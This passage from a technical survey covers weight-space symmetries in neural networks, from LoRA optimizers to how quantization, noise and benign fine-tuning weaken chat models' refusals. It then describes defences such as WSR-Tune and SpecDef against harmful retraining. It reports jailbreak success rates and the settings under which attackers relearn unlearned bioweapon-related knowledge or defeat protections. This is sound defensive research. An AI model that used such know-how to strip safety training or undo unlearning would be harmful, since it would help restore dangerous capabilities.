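Yen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Done RITE*, worked out how replacing (B, A) with (cB, A/c) affects training under common optimizers. A training step changes BA partly by moving B and partly by moving A. Under gradient descent, the rescaling divides the first part of the change by c² and multiplies the second by c². Under Adam, the factor is c instead of c². With c = 10, the ratio between the two parts therefore changes by a factor of 10,000 under gradient descent and 100 under Adam.

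This matters in practice because LoRA usually starts with one matrix at zero and the other at random values, so BA is zero and the model is unchanged at first. The two matrices then have very different magnitudes. Yen and colleagues observed that one often changed a great deal during training while the other barely changed. Giving the matrices separate learning rates helps, but adds another setting to tune.

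Their optimizer, LoRA-RITE, removes the dependence on c. To update one matrix, it first removes the other matrix's size from the gradient. It then normalizes the result, much as Adam does but with a small matrix instead of a separate number for each weight. Finally, it divides by the other matrix's size. In the two-weight network without momentum, u moves by η/|v| and v by η/|u|, so the product changes by about 2η for every equivalent pair.

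Adjusting each weight separately, as Adam does, can't in general ensure that equivalent versions of a LoRA are treated alike, because an invertible matrix between B and A can mix their coordinates. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that SGD treats versions alike if they differ by a rotation, and Adam only if they differ by reordering and sign flips. LoRA-RITE treats all equivalent versions alike, as long as B and A have full rank.

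When Yen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B, it scored 55.50% on GSM8K with LoRA-RITE, 50.64% with Lamb, the next best optimizer, and 48.37% with Adam. On Gemma 2B, LoRA-RITE improved on Adam by 4.6% on a collection of instruction-following tasks and by 3.5% across four other benchmarks. LoRA-RITE also differs from Adam in ways other than its treatment of c, so we can't credit all of these gains to the symmetry.

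Several later optimizers have the same goal:

- *AltLoRA* (2025) keeps its updates independent of the factorization even with momentum, which an earlier method called ScaledAdam fails to do.
- *LoRA-Muon* (2026) builds its update from projections onto the directions that B and A span, which don't change when one switches to an equivalent pair.
- *LoRA-TSD* (2026) chooses a change to the product BA first and then divides it between the two matrices.
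- Ding (2026), in *Rotated Manifold Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation*, also optimizes the product directly, without ever building the full-sized matrix.

The choice of B and A can also mislead anyone who inspects or prunes an adapter. Kim proves that, under certain conditions, deleting one of the adapter's rank components can change BA by any amount above a minimum, depending only on which of the pairs with the same product BA is used. A component's apparent importance may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of B and A.

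None of these optimizers compensates for rescaling in the frozen model. Suppose someone multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten before adding a LoRA to the incoming weights. An update of a given size then changes the neuron's contribution to the output only a tenth as much. LoRA-RITE makes the update independent of how the product BA is factored into B and A, but the person fine-tuning the model still has to choose a suitable learning rate.

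### The case for removing symmetries

Some researchers regard symmetries as an obstacle to training. In the two-weight network, both gradients are zero at (0, 0), so training can never leave that point, whatever the target. Training is also slow nearby. At (0.01, 0.01), u² + v² is 0.0002, compared with 2 at (1, 1), so the output changes 10,000 times more slowly. LoRA avoids this problem by starting only one of its two matrices at zero.

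Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients and remain identical, so the pair can never do more than a single neuron could. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) prove a general version of this in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*. Many symmetries include a reflection, such as swapping two neurons. Gradient descent can't escape the set of weights that a reflection leaves unchanged, so a network that starts there behaves as if it had fewer weights. Weight decay also pulls the network towards such states.

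A remedy called syre changes weight decay so that it pulls each weight towards its own small random value instead of zero. Two identical neurons then have different targets and drift apart. This provably removes every reflection symmetry from the training objective if there are only countably many. Removing continuous symmetries, such as rotations, also requires a slightly different strength of weight decay for each weight.

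Syre helped substantially where collapse was already a problem. In one test, a simple classifier used last-layer features from a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images, and Syre raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 32.5%. Features from the previous layer gave about 46% with or without Syre, so symmetry explained only part of the last layer's weakness. Syre also helped a simulated walking robot keep learning as the ground's friction repeatedly changed. It made no significant difference in ordinary training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that the same loss of plasticity may affect language model fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

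Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, removed symmetries from the architecture instead. They froze some of each neuron's weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron, so the neurons were no longer freely interchangeable. They tried this on Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights. Symmetries make that distribution harder to approximate because they give it many equivalent peaks. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

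| Bayesian network | Standard | Some weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Fully connected, 16 layers | 13.5% | 55.2% |
| ResNet20 | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| ResNet110 | 75.7% | 77.4% |

Freezing weights allowed the 16-layer network to train when it otherwise failed, but made little difference to the others. Lim and colleagues also trained 300 ordinary ResNets with frozen weights and 300 without, and measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. The loss fell steadily in all the networks with frozen weights, but in only 26.3% of the standard ones. Even so, the networks with frozen weights could take longer to train.

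Engineers can still use symmetries once training ends, even after removing them from training. Syre's random targets no longer play any role at that point, so an engineer can rescale a ReLU network's neurons before rounding or pruning it. Ziyin and colleagues call symmetry neither good nor bad in itself, and warn that a model with none may be more prone to overfitting.

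## Safety behaviour under compression, noise and ordinary fine-tuning

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured perplexity or accuracy on ordinary tasks. Those tests contain few harmful requests, so a model can maintain its scores while refusing fewer of them. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists rounding, noise in the weights or activations, and hardware faults among the possible causes of lost refusals, none of which requires an attacker. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more often instead.

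### Rounding the weights

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit rounding with other weight errors of the same size in three chat models with three to four billion weights. In the "forced start" setting, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and counted how often the model continued the answer. In the "free start" setting, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts from scratch.

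Rounding increased harmful output in one model and reduced it in another. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

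Kaya then made control models by adding artificial errors to the original weights. Three controls shuffled the real rounding errors within groups of 64 weights, three used normally distributed noise, and one reversed the sign of every error. The table shows the change in compliance from the 16-bit model, in percentage points. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format from llama.cpp. No change smaller than 4 points is statistically significant.

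| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ, same 4-bit format | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The random errors had almost no effect on average, but individual errors changed Llama's compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points. An error's size therefore doesn't determine its effect on refusals, which depends heavily on the error's exact pattern. Perplexity is also a poor warning sign. Adding half of the real rounding error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely changed how well it predicted harmless text.

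These results are relevant to symmetries because switching to equivalent weights before rounding changes the rounding errors. AWQ does this by rescaling channels, and here its output used the same format as plain rounding. It removed Llama's shift but left most of Qwen's. The comparison is close to a controlled test of how rescaling affects refusals, although AWQ software often clips some weights as well.

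Most of the scores come from an automated judge. Kaya labelled a sample of the forced-start replies by hand and estimated a larger shift for Qwen, 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide but excludes zero, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

### Rounding the key-value cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. They tested eleven chat models and counted how many of the original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2%, LLaMA-3.1-8B 0.8% and Gemma-2-9B 0.2%. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits.

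Qwen's refusals disappeared as part of a general collapse, since its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Mistral's case is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%, which an engineer would probably accept.

Using one scale for a whole layer caused much of the damage. When Xu and colleagues rounded only Qwen's first layer to 3 bits this way, the model lost 82.9% of its refusals. With a separate scale for each channel, it lost 21.4%. In Mistral's most sensitive layer, switching to per-channel scales reduced the loss from 22.3% to 6.7%.

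Rescaling could in principle even out the channels without a finer set of scales, but RoPE allows only one scale factor for each pair of key coordinates, and quantizing the keys caused most of the damage in eight of the nine main models. Xu and colleagues instead kept the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits, which cut the model's loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and required 7% more cache memory.

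### Noise, pruning and unlearning

Kaya's results for random errors fit an earlier finding by ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2024). As Kaya summarizes it, random changes to the weights leave a model's safety intact on average if they stay within a certain distance of the original weights, a region called the safety basin. However, a single random error inside the basin can still shift refusals by several points. Balancing a model's weights against noise might widen the basin, but only if the weights behind its refusals are out of balance.

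Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) used pruning and low-rank edits to look for the parts of a model that its safety depends on. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), they found safety-critical regions among both neurons and ranks. A matrix's ranks are the separate directions that singular value decomposition splits it into, ordered by strength.

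Rotating a weight matrix can change which weights a pruning method removes, but it can't protect refusals from a low-rank edit that targets the matrix's singular directions. Those directions rotate with the matrix, so deleting one has the same effect on the network's function as it would have had before the rotation.

Rounding can also undo unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that unlearning had removed. This can happen when unlearning changes a weight too little to survive rounding. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.45 and the grid has steps of 0.25, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. A transformation that permits a finer grid should preserve more of these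 changes, but this is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measured result.

### What rotation does to safety scores

Wee and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 4 bits and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Each entry in the table gives average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks, then the SafetyBench score. All the 4-bit versions use GPTQ for the final rounding. The last row shows their method, CAQ.

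| Version | LLaMA3.1-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16 bits | 67.2% / 50.3% | 60.1% / 42.7% | 67.8% / 61.9% |
| Chat model, 16 bits | 68.0% / 62.6% | 62.3% / 50.0% | 68.7% / 69.4% |
| 4 bits, no transformation | 36.5% / 36.6% | 32.6% / 35.7% | 29.9% / 36.9% |
| QuaRot | 63.0% / 54.8% | 58.4% / 47.1% | 65.7% / 65.2% |
| SpinQuant | 64.6% / 54.9% | 58.6% / 48.2% | 65.9% / 65.6% |
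| OSTQuant | 65.3% / 57.5% | 60.2% / 48.9% | 67.0% / 66.5% |
| CAQ | 65.5% / 60.1% | 59.1% / 49.7% | 66.4% / 66.8% |

QuaRot's rotations raised LLaMA3.1-8B's safety score by 18 points and its ordinary accuracy by 27. Without a transformation, the damaged model could hardly answer questions of any kind. The rotations improved its safety score by restoring its general ability to answer questions.

The losses that remain after rotation show no consistent pattern either. Compared with their 16-bit chat versions, LLaMA3.1-8B lost 5.0 points of ordinary accuracy and 7.8 points of safety under QuaRot, while LLaMA2-7B lost 4.0 and 2.9 points respectively.

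SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether it refuses a request. There is much less evidence on how rotation affects refusals. Xu and colleagues applied Hadamard rotations like QuaRot's to the cache in eight combinations of model and bit width, and the rotation made safety worse in one of them, Qwen at 2 bits.

Refusal counts are hard to interpret in a model this badly damaged, because an automated classifier may count garbled text as a refusal. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits, the model lost 18 refusals. When they also rounded the values, it lost only 8, because many replies no longer made sense. A rotation that makes a broken model more coherent could therefore make it look less safe.

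A better test would use a model that still works at 4 bits without rotation, such as those Kaya studied, and count its refusals with and without rotation. No such test seems to have been published. It would need several random rotations, since Kaya's controls suggest that a single one could raise or lower the refusal rate by a few points.

### Why a symmetry does not single out safety

A symmetry leaves every output of the model unchanged, including its refusals. It can only change how much damage later compression, noise or fine-tuning does. A rotation that reduces rounding error throughout the model usually helps preserve refusals for the same reason it helps preserve arithmetic.

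The choice of equivalent weights can still favour one behaviour over another, and it can do so by accident. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and two outgoing weights, one of 4 that leads to an output for an ordinary task and one of 1 that leads to an output for refusals. With a positive input x and absolute noise of variance s², the noise in each output has the variance

ordinary task: (1² + 4²)s²x² = 17s²x²

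refusal: (1² + 1²)s²x² = 2s²x²

An engineer who looks only at the ordinary task would double the incoming weight and halve the outgoing ones, which gives

ordinary task: (2² + 2²)s²x² = 8s²x²

refusal: (2² + 0.5²)s²x² = 4.25s²x²

The network computes the same function as before, and its ordinary output is less than half as noisy, but the noise in its refusal output has more than doubled. An engineer who measured both outputs could have chosen a compromise or kept the original weights. Choosing weights that protect refusals in particular requires some information about refusals.

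The more safety overlaps with a model's other abilities, the less a change of coordinates can protect it without also restricting other learning. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the weights matter mainly for safety. But Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) found that the directions involved in safety overlap heavily with those involved in general usefulness.

### Choosing a transformation with safety in mind

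CAQ, Wee and colleagues' method, brings in information about safety by comparing a chat model with the base model it came from. It starts from OSTQuant's rotations and scale factors and adjusts them by gradient descent, leaving the original weights alone. The loss has two parts:

loss = KL(chat, rounded) − 0.75 · KL(base, rounded)

KL measures how far the second model's token probabilities are from the first's. The first term pulls the rounded model towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities at each point. The second term pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Wee and colleagues reasoned that safety training affects the probabilities of these tokens, so they could use 128 samples of ordinary Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts.

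They also trained the same transformations with other objectives. On LLaMA3.1-8B, minimizing the squared error gave a SafetyBench score of 57.2%, the ordinary KL term gave 58.0%, and CAQ gave 60.1%. CAQ therefore scored two to three points higher on safety, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 62.2% and 62.7% across the objectives. Optimizing LLaMA2-7B with CAQ took about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs no slower.

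The evidence for a general benefit is weaker. Wee and colleagues chose the weight of 0.75 after comparing SafetyBench scores on LLaMA3.1-8B itself, where weights of 0.5 and 1 gave 58.1% and 59.0%. On LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, CAQ beat OSTQuant by only 0.8 and 0.3 points. Van Breugel and colleagues found that OSTQuant's transformations are not strictly function-preserving, so part of the gain could come from changing the function before rounding rather than from choosing among equivalent weights.

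The refusal direction is a direction in the residual stream along which activations differ when a model refuses. Kaya found that activation along it doesn't reliably predict behaviour after rounding, so choosing a transformation that protects this direction instead may not preserve refusals. Plain 4-bit rounding reduced Qwen2.5-3B's activation along the direction by 0.80 and made the model more compliant, whereas MXFP4 reduced it by 0.61 and hardly changed compliance.

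### Harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. In a recent example, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and then tried to elicit harmful answers with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. On average, 53.8% of the attempts succeeded.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found almost no conflict between the gradients for the new task and those for safety when the data were harmless. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It was 0.02 for harmless data and fell to −0.16 when all the data were harmful.

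Curvature offers a possible explanation for why safety can still suffer. If a model is near a minimum of the loss on refusals, a small change d in its weights raises that loss by about

½ · dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian of the loss on refusals. This amount is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, even if the change was not aimed at refusals. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, so many small sideways movements can add up.

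One remedy is to freeze the weights that matter most for refusals. In Kim and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B, freezing 10% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53.8% to 34.0%, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4%. They suspected that freezing individual weights was the wrong approach because refusals depend on combinations of weights.

### Freezing weights in rotated coordinates

Their method, WSR-Tune, rotates each weight matrix before choosing what to freeze:

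1. Run the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and collect the activations that enter each layer.
2. Find the rotation U whose columns are the main directions of those activations, in order of strength.
3. Replace the weight matrix W with W̃ = WU. The layer computes the same output as before, because W̃(Uᵀx) = Wx for every input x.
4. Score each entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient on the refusal examples, and freeze the top 10% in each layer.
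5. Fine-tune the other entries on the new task.

A small example shows why the coordinates matter. Suppose an output has weights of 3 and 1 on two inputs, and refusal prompts always produce the input (1, 1), giving an output of 4. Suppose the new task uses the input (1, 0) and needs an output of 4 instead of 3. Freezing the first weight prevents the model from learning the task. If only the second is frozen, the first must grow to 4, which changes the output for refusal prompts to 5.

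After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates are the sum and difference of the weights, each divided by √2. Freezing the sum and training the difference changes the weights to 4 and 0, which gives the right output for the new task and still gives 4 for refusal prompts.

The rotation exactly preserves the function at the start, apart from numerical error, but it gives little protection by itself. If G is the gradient with respect to W, then the gradient with respect to W̃ is GU. A step of plain gradient descent changes W̃ by −ηGU, and so changes W by

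−ηGUUᵀ = −ηG

Ordinary training would have taken this same step. Kim and colleagues used a version of Adam, for which the two steps differ, but the freezing is still meant to provide the protection. Fine-tuning then changes the function, as it must for the model to learn anything.

The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with WSR-Tune on mathematics problems. Each entry gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on the new task.

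| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% / 45.9% | 1.4% / 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% / 21.5% | 6.4% / 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% / 69.8% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate in all six models, and accuracy fell in only one. The reduction was large for the two Llama-2 models and small for Qwen and Gemma, which had less safety to lose. Some competing methods made models safer but taught them much less of the new task. AsFT, for example, reduced the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 5.3%, but accuracy on the new task was only 19.7%.

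It is unclear how much of this is due to the rotation. In the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 34.0% when 10% of the original weights were frozen and 14.7% when 10% of the rotated weights were frozen. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, freezing the most important original weights already reduced the rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. The rotation lowered the attack success rate by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4 points.

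Another test by Kim and colleagues suggests how much chance might contribute to that 2.3-point difference. They repeated the Llama-2-7B-Chat experiment after also reordering each layer's outputs and flipping some of their signs. In exact arithmetic, this should not change which entries are frozen or how training proceeds. But the attack success rate was 8.4% instead of 6.9%, so small numerical differences can apparently shift the result by more than a point.

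The rotation makes the freezing more selective, though far from perfectly so. Measured directly on new examples with the rotation, the frozen directions accounted for 53% of the activations' sum of squares on safety prompts and 36% on mathematics problems. Without the rotation, the shares were 32% and 29%. Safety and mathematics still share many directions, as the work by Ponkshe and colleagues would suggest.

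Finding the rotations for Llama-2-7B-Chat took nine and a half minutes, on top of the 39 minutes of fine-tuning. The method also needs a set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, multiplying W̃ by Uᵀ gives back an ordinary weight matrix, so the model needs no extra computation when it runs.

A version for LoRA took about a third as long as the full method, including the search for the rotations. LoRA normally starts with BA = 0, which would leave nothing relevant to freeze. Kim and colleagues instead move the strongest singular directions of W into B and A and keep the remainder fixed, so the sum still equals W at the start. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this version lowered the attack success rate from 25.9% to 7.4% and accuracy from 36.2% to 33.5%. On a news classification task, it was no safer than ordinary LoRA.

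All of this depends on the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model, because anyone who doesn't want the protection can train the frozen entries too.

### What exact preservation gives up

Methods that may change the function have more options, because they can teach the model to refuse. SafeGrad keeps training on safety examples alongside the user's data. At each step, it calculates one gradient for the user's task and one for safety. If they conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

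g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

SafeGrad adds the safety gradient to each fine-tuning update, so every step can repair some of the damage from earlier ones. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on data in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to between 35% and 54% of harmful prompts. With SafeGrad, it gave unsafe answers to at most 4.4%, and average accuracy on the user's task was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad needed only 100 safety examples, but it calculates two gradients at every step.

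Other methods repair a model after fine-tuning. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a model that had learned from harmful examples. More noise made the model less harmful but also less accurate, with accuracy falling to 0.7% at the highest noise level. They then replaced the noise with a change in the direction that most increases the loss on harmful answers, and trained the model so that this change would have little effect on its performance on the user's task. Their method reduced average harmfulness by up to 21.2% compared with a standard safety-trained model, and accuracy on the user's task was slightly higher.

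No symmetry could make this repair. The loss on harmful answers is constant along a continuous symmetry, so its gradient has no component in that direction. The change that Wang and colleagues add therefore consists entirely of movements that violate the strict condition.

Engineers can combine the two approaches, since safety training can also take place in rotated coordinates. Kim and colleagues combined WSR-Tune with SEAL, which selects fine-tuning examples that are compatible with safety. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, SEAL alone resulted in an attack success rate of 10.3% and an accuracy of 45.2%. Adding WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate to 1.0% and raised accuracy to 48.7%.

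## Hindering deliberate retraining without changing the function

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on harmful examples, and a defence such as WSR-Tune works only if that person chooses to use it. A defence against tampering therefore has to be in the weights before release. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced one called SpecDef (Spectral Deformation) in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. It changes a model's weights so that the model gives the same answers but breaks when someone tries to train it further. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo the defence.

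### How curvature limits training speed

The theory behind SpecDef uses a number L such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most L·d. L is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

Two standard results connect L to the length of training. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L finds a gradient no larger than ε within

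(L·D/ε)² steps

If the loss is convex, Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best guarantee of any method that uses only gradients, gets within ε of the lowest loss in about

D·√(2L/ε) steps

Making L a hundred times larger multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by 10.

Both formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps needed, so training may take fewer. Training becomes slow when high curvature requires a low learning rate that other weights have to share, as with the neurons (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) in the section on fine-tuning. If one neuron has weights (1000, 0.001), a second neuron with weights (1, 1) needs about 173,000 steps to halve its error.

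Rosati and colleagues chose to slow training by raising the curvature after ruling out two other methods. One was to place the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare and hard to find. The other was to move the starting weights further from the harmful ones, but fine-tuning usually requires only small changes.

### A bound from a single weight matrix

The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 64 quintillion entries, too many to calculate in full. The main theorem in Rosati and colleagues' paper instead guarantees a minimum curvature based on one weight matrix.

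The Hessian consists of blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices, and its largest singular value is at least as large as that of any block. Some blocks are products of the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix and A and C contain the inputs, the slopes of the activation functions and other weights. A chain of three weights, f = c · b · a · x, shows where this form comes from. The second derivative of f with respect to a and c is b·x, so a larger b makes a and c interact more strongly. For matrices, the bound is

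σ₁(H) ≥ σ_r(A) · σ₁(B) · σ_s(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch a vector, and σ_r and σ_s are the r-th and s-th largest. The cosines measure how closely the matrices' stretching directions align. With everything else fixed, multiplying σ₁(B) by ten multiplies the guaranteed curvature by ten. But if either cosine is zero, the bound guarantees no curvature. Altering several singular values in several matrices makes a zero cosine less likely to matter.

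Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on a tiny attention layer with four-dimensional inputs. When they raised the largest singular value of the layer's value matrix from 1 to 1,000, the largest singular value of the output's Hessian rose from about 2.5 to about 1,400. The bound guaranteed a value of at least about 260.

### The construction

SpecDef has four steps:

1. Choose a few of the model's weight matrices. The main language-model tests used five, picked at random.
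2. Split each matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values.
3. Multiply the largest singular values, usually the top 25, by a factor α. This gives a new matrix W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
4. Insert a compensating layer M = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′.

The two layers together do what W did alone:

MW′ = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹UᵀUΣ′Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W

For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). W makes the vector (1, 1) three times longer and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Multiplying the larger singular value by 1,000 gives W′, with rows (1500.5, 1499.5) and (1499.5, 1500.5). The compensating layer has rows (0.5005, −0.4995) and (−0.4995, 0.5005), and its product with W′ is W.

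No activation function separates M from W′, so the construction also works in models with GELU or SwiGLU. Rosati and colleagues state that an existing layer could compensate in networks with positively homogeneous activation functions. This can't be true in general for ReLU, because ReLU allows only reorderings and positive scalings of neurons, and M usually mixes neurons. They avoid the problem in their experiments by inserting a new layer.

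The preparation is quick. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds.

### Relearning removed knowledge

The main test used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The unlearning method ELM had reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these questions to 20.4%, no better than guessing. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,020 of the questions and tested it on 255 others. They stopped training when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps.

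They gave the same treatment to nine other publicly released models, each protected by an earlier method. The table shows the average number of steps some of these models took to reach 60% accuracy at three learning rates.

| Version | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
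| NPO-SAM | Not reached | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | Not reached | 70 | 50 |
| ELM plus SpecDef, α = 10,000 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Most of the ten earlier defences would have looked successful if tested only at the lowest learning rate. At the highest rate, all ten failed. Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of its training data from the start, lasted longest, at 126 steps.

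With SpecDef, accuracy stayed at about 20%, but only because the model broke. Its perplexity had already doubled by the first check, after ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success, since an attacker wants a model that works. But the theory describes training that continues very slowly, not a model that breaks. Because every run ended when the model collapsed, the test doesn't show whether further training could have repaired it.

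### Harmful fine-tuning, larger models and images

The factor α has to be large, because a small one can help the attacker. In another test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions and answers. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected model needed 293 steps before an automated classifier judged more than 60% of its answers harmful. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps with 67% of the answers judged harmful, and not all of the models had collapsed. The attack was faster for the same reason that training is faster from the weights (10, 0.1) than from (1, 1), as long as the steps aren't too large. With α = 1,000,000, every model collapsed by the first check, and the classifier judged at most 4.3% of the answers harmful.

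GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar threshold when the attacker trained a LoRA. Without protection, harmful fine-tuning succeeded in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 1,000, some models became harmful within about 16 steps without collapsing, but with α = 10,000, all of them collapsed within ten steps.

The image tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates pictures from text. A method called ESD had been used to remove the model's ability to generate nudity, and Rosati and colleagues tried to restore it with a LoRA trained on 50 images. With the LoRA, the model produced nudity in 119 of 205 test images without further protection, in 62 with an earlier defence called IMMA, and in none with SpecDef at α = 10,000. Reducing the count to zero required altering at least 25 of the model's cross-attention matrices, which connect the text to the image. With five altered matrices,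 83 images contained nudity.

In a second image test, the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's painting style. With α = 10,000, SpecDef prevented this for all 50 epochs at the usual learning rate, while IMMA failed within ten. But the style returned at the two lowest of the five learning rates, and preventing it at all five required α of at least 1,000,000. At the strongest settings, the model produced only black images.

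Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers that use curvature or the structure of the weight matrices. Muon was the most effective against the defence. At its highest learning rate, the model relearned the WMDP-Bio answers in 140 steps with α = 1,000, faster than the 316 steps needed without SpecDef, but every run collapsed with α = 100,000. AdaHessian failed in every run with α = 10,000, and Sophia with α = 1,000. The α needed to block retraining therefore depends on the optimizer.

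### What the defence costs

Until someone retrains it, the protected model works almost exactly like the original. Even with α at a billion, scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC and HellaSwag) changed by at most one point, and perplexity by 0.02. These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning but don't test refusals.

SpecDef's largest drawback is that it blocks all training, including harmless fine-tuning. A hospital couldn't adapt the model to its records, and a company couldn't train it to write in a house style. The developer can keep an unprotected copy to train further, but everyone else loses one of the main reasons to download a model's weights instead of using it through a website. Rosati and colleagues hope that later methods could block training on only certain kinds of data.

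The compensating layers also take up memory and computing time. Each is a square matrix with as many rows as the altered layer has outputs. In a model with the dimensions of the example in the first section, a compensating layer after an attention output matrix would have 16.8 million weights, and one after a gate matrix 205.5 million. A few such layers add little to a large model, but altering nearly every layer of SmolLM2-360M increased its parameter count from 360 million to 876 million.

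The defence also interferes with quantization, which Rosati and colleagues tried as a possible attack and found immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. They present this as an advantage, but many people run open models at 4 or 8 bits because they don't have enough memory for the full weights, and those users couldn't use the protected model either.

In the small example, the only trace of the smaller singular value in W′ is the difference between 1500.5 and 1499.5. An 8-bit grid with a shared scale has a step of about 11.8, so all four entries round to the same number. After compensation, both rows of the product are (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the layer's outputs depend only on the sum of its two inputs. The common 16-bit floating-point format would also round all four entries to 1500.

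### The conflict with robustness to noise
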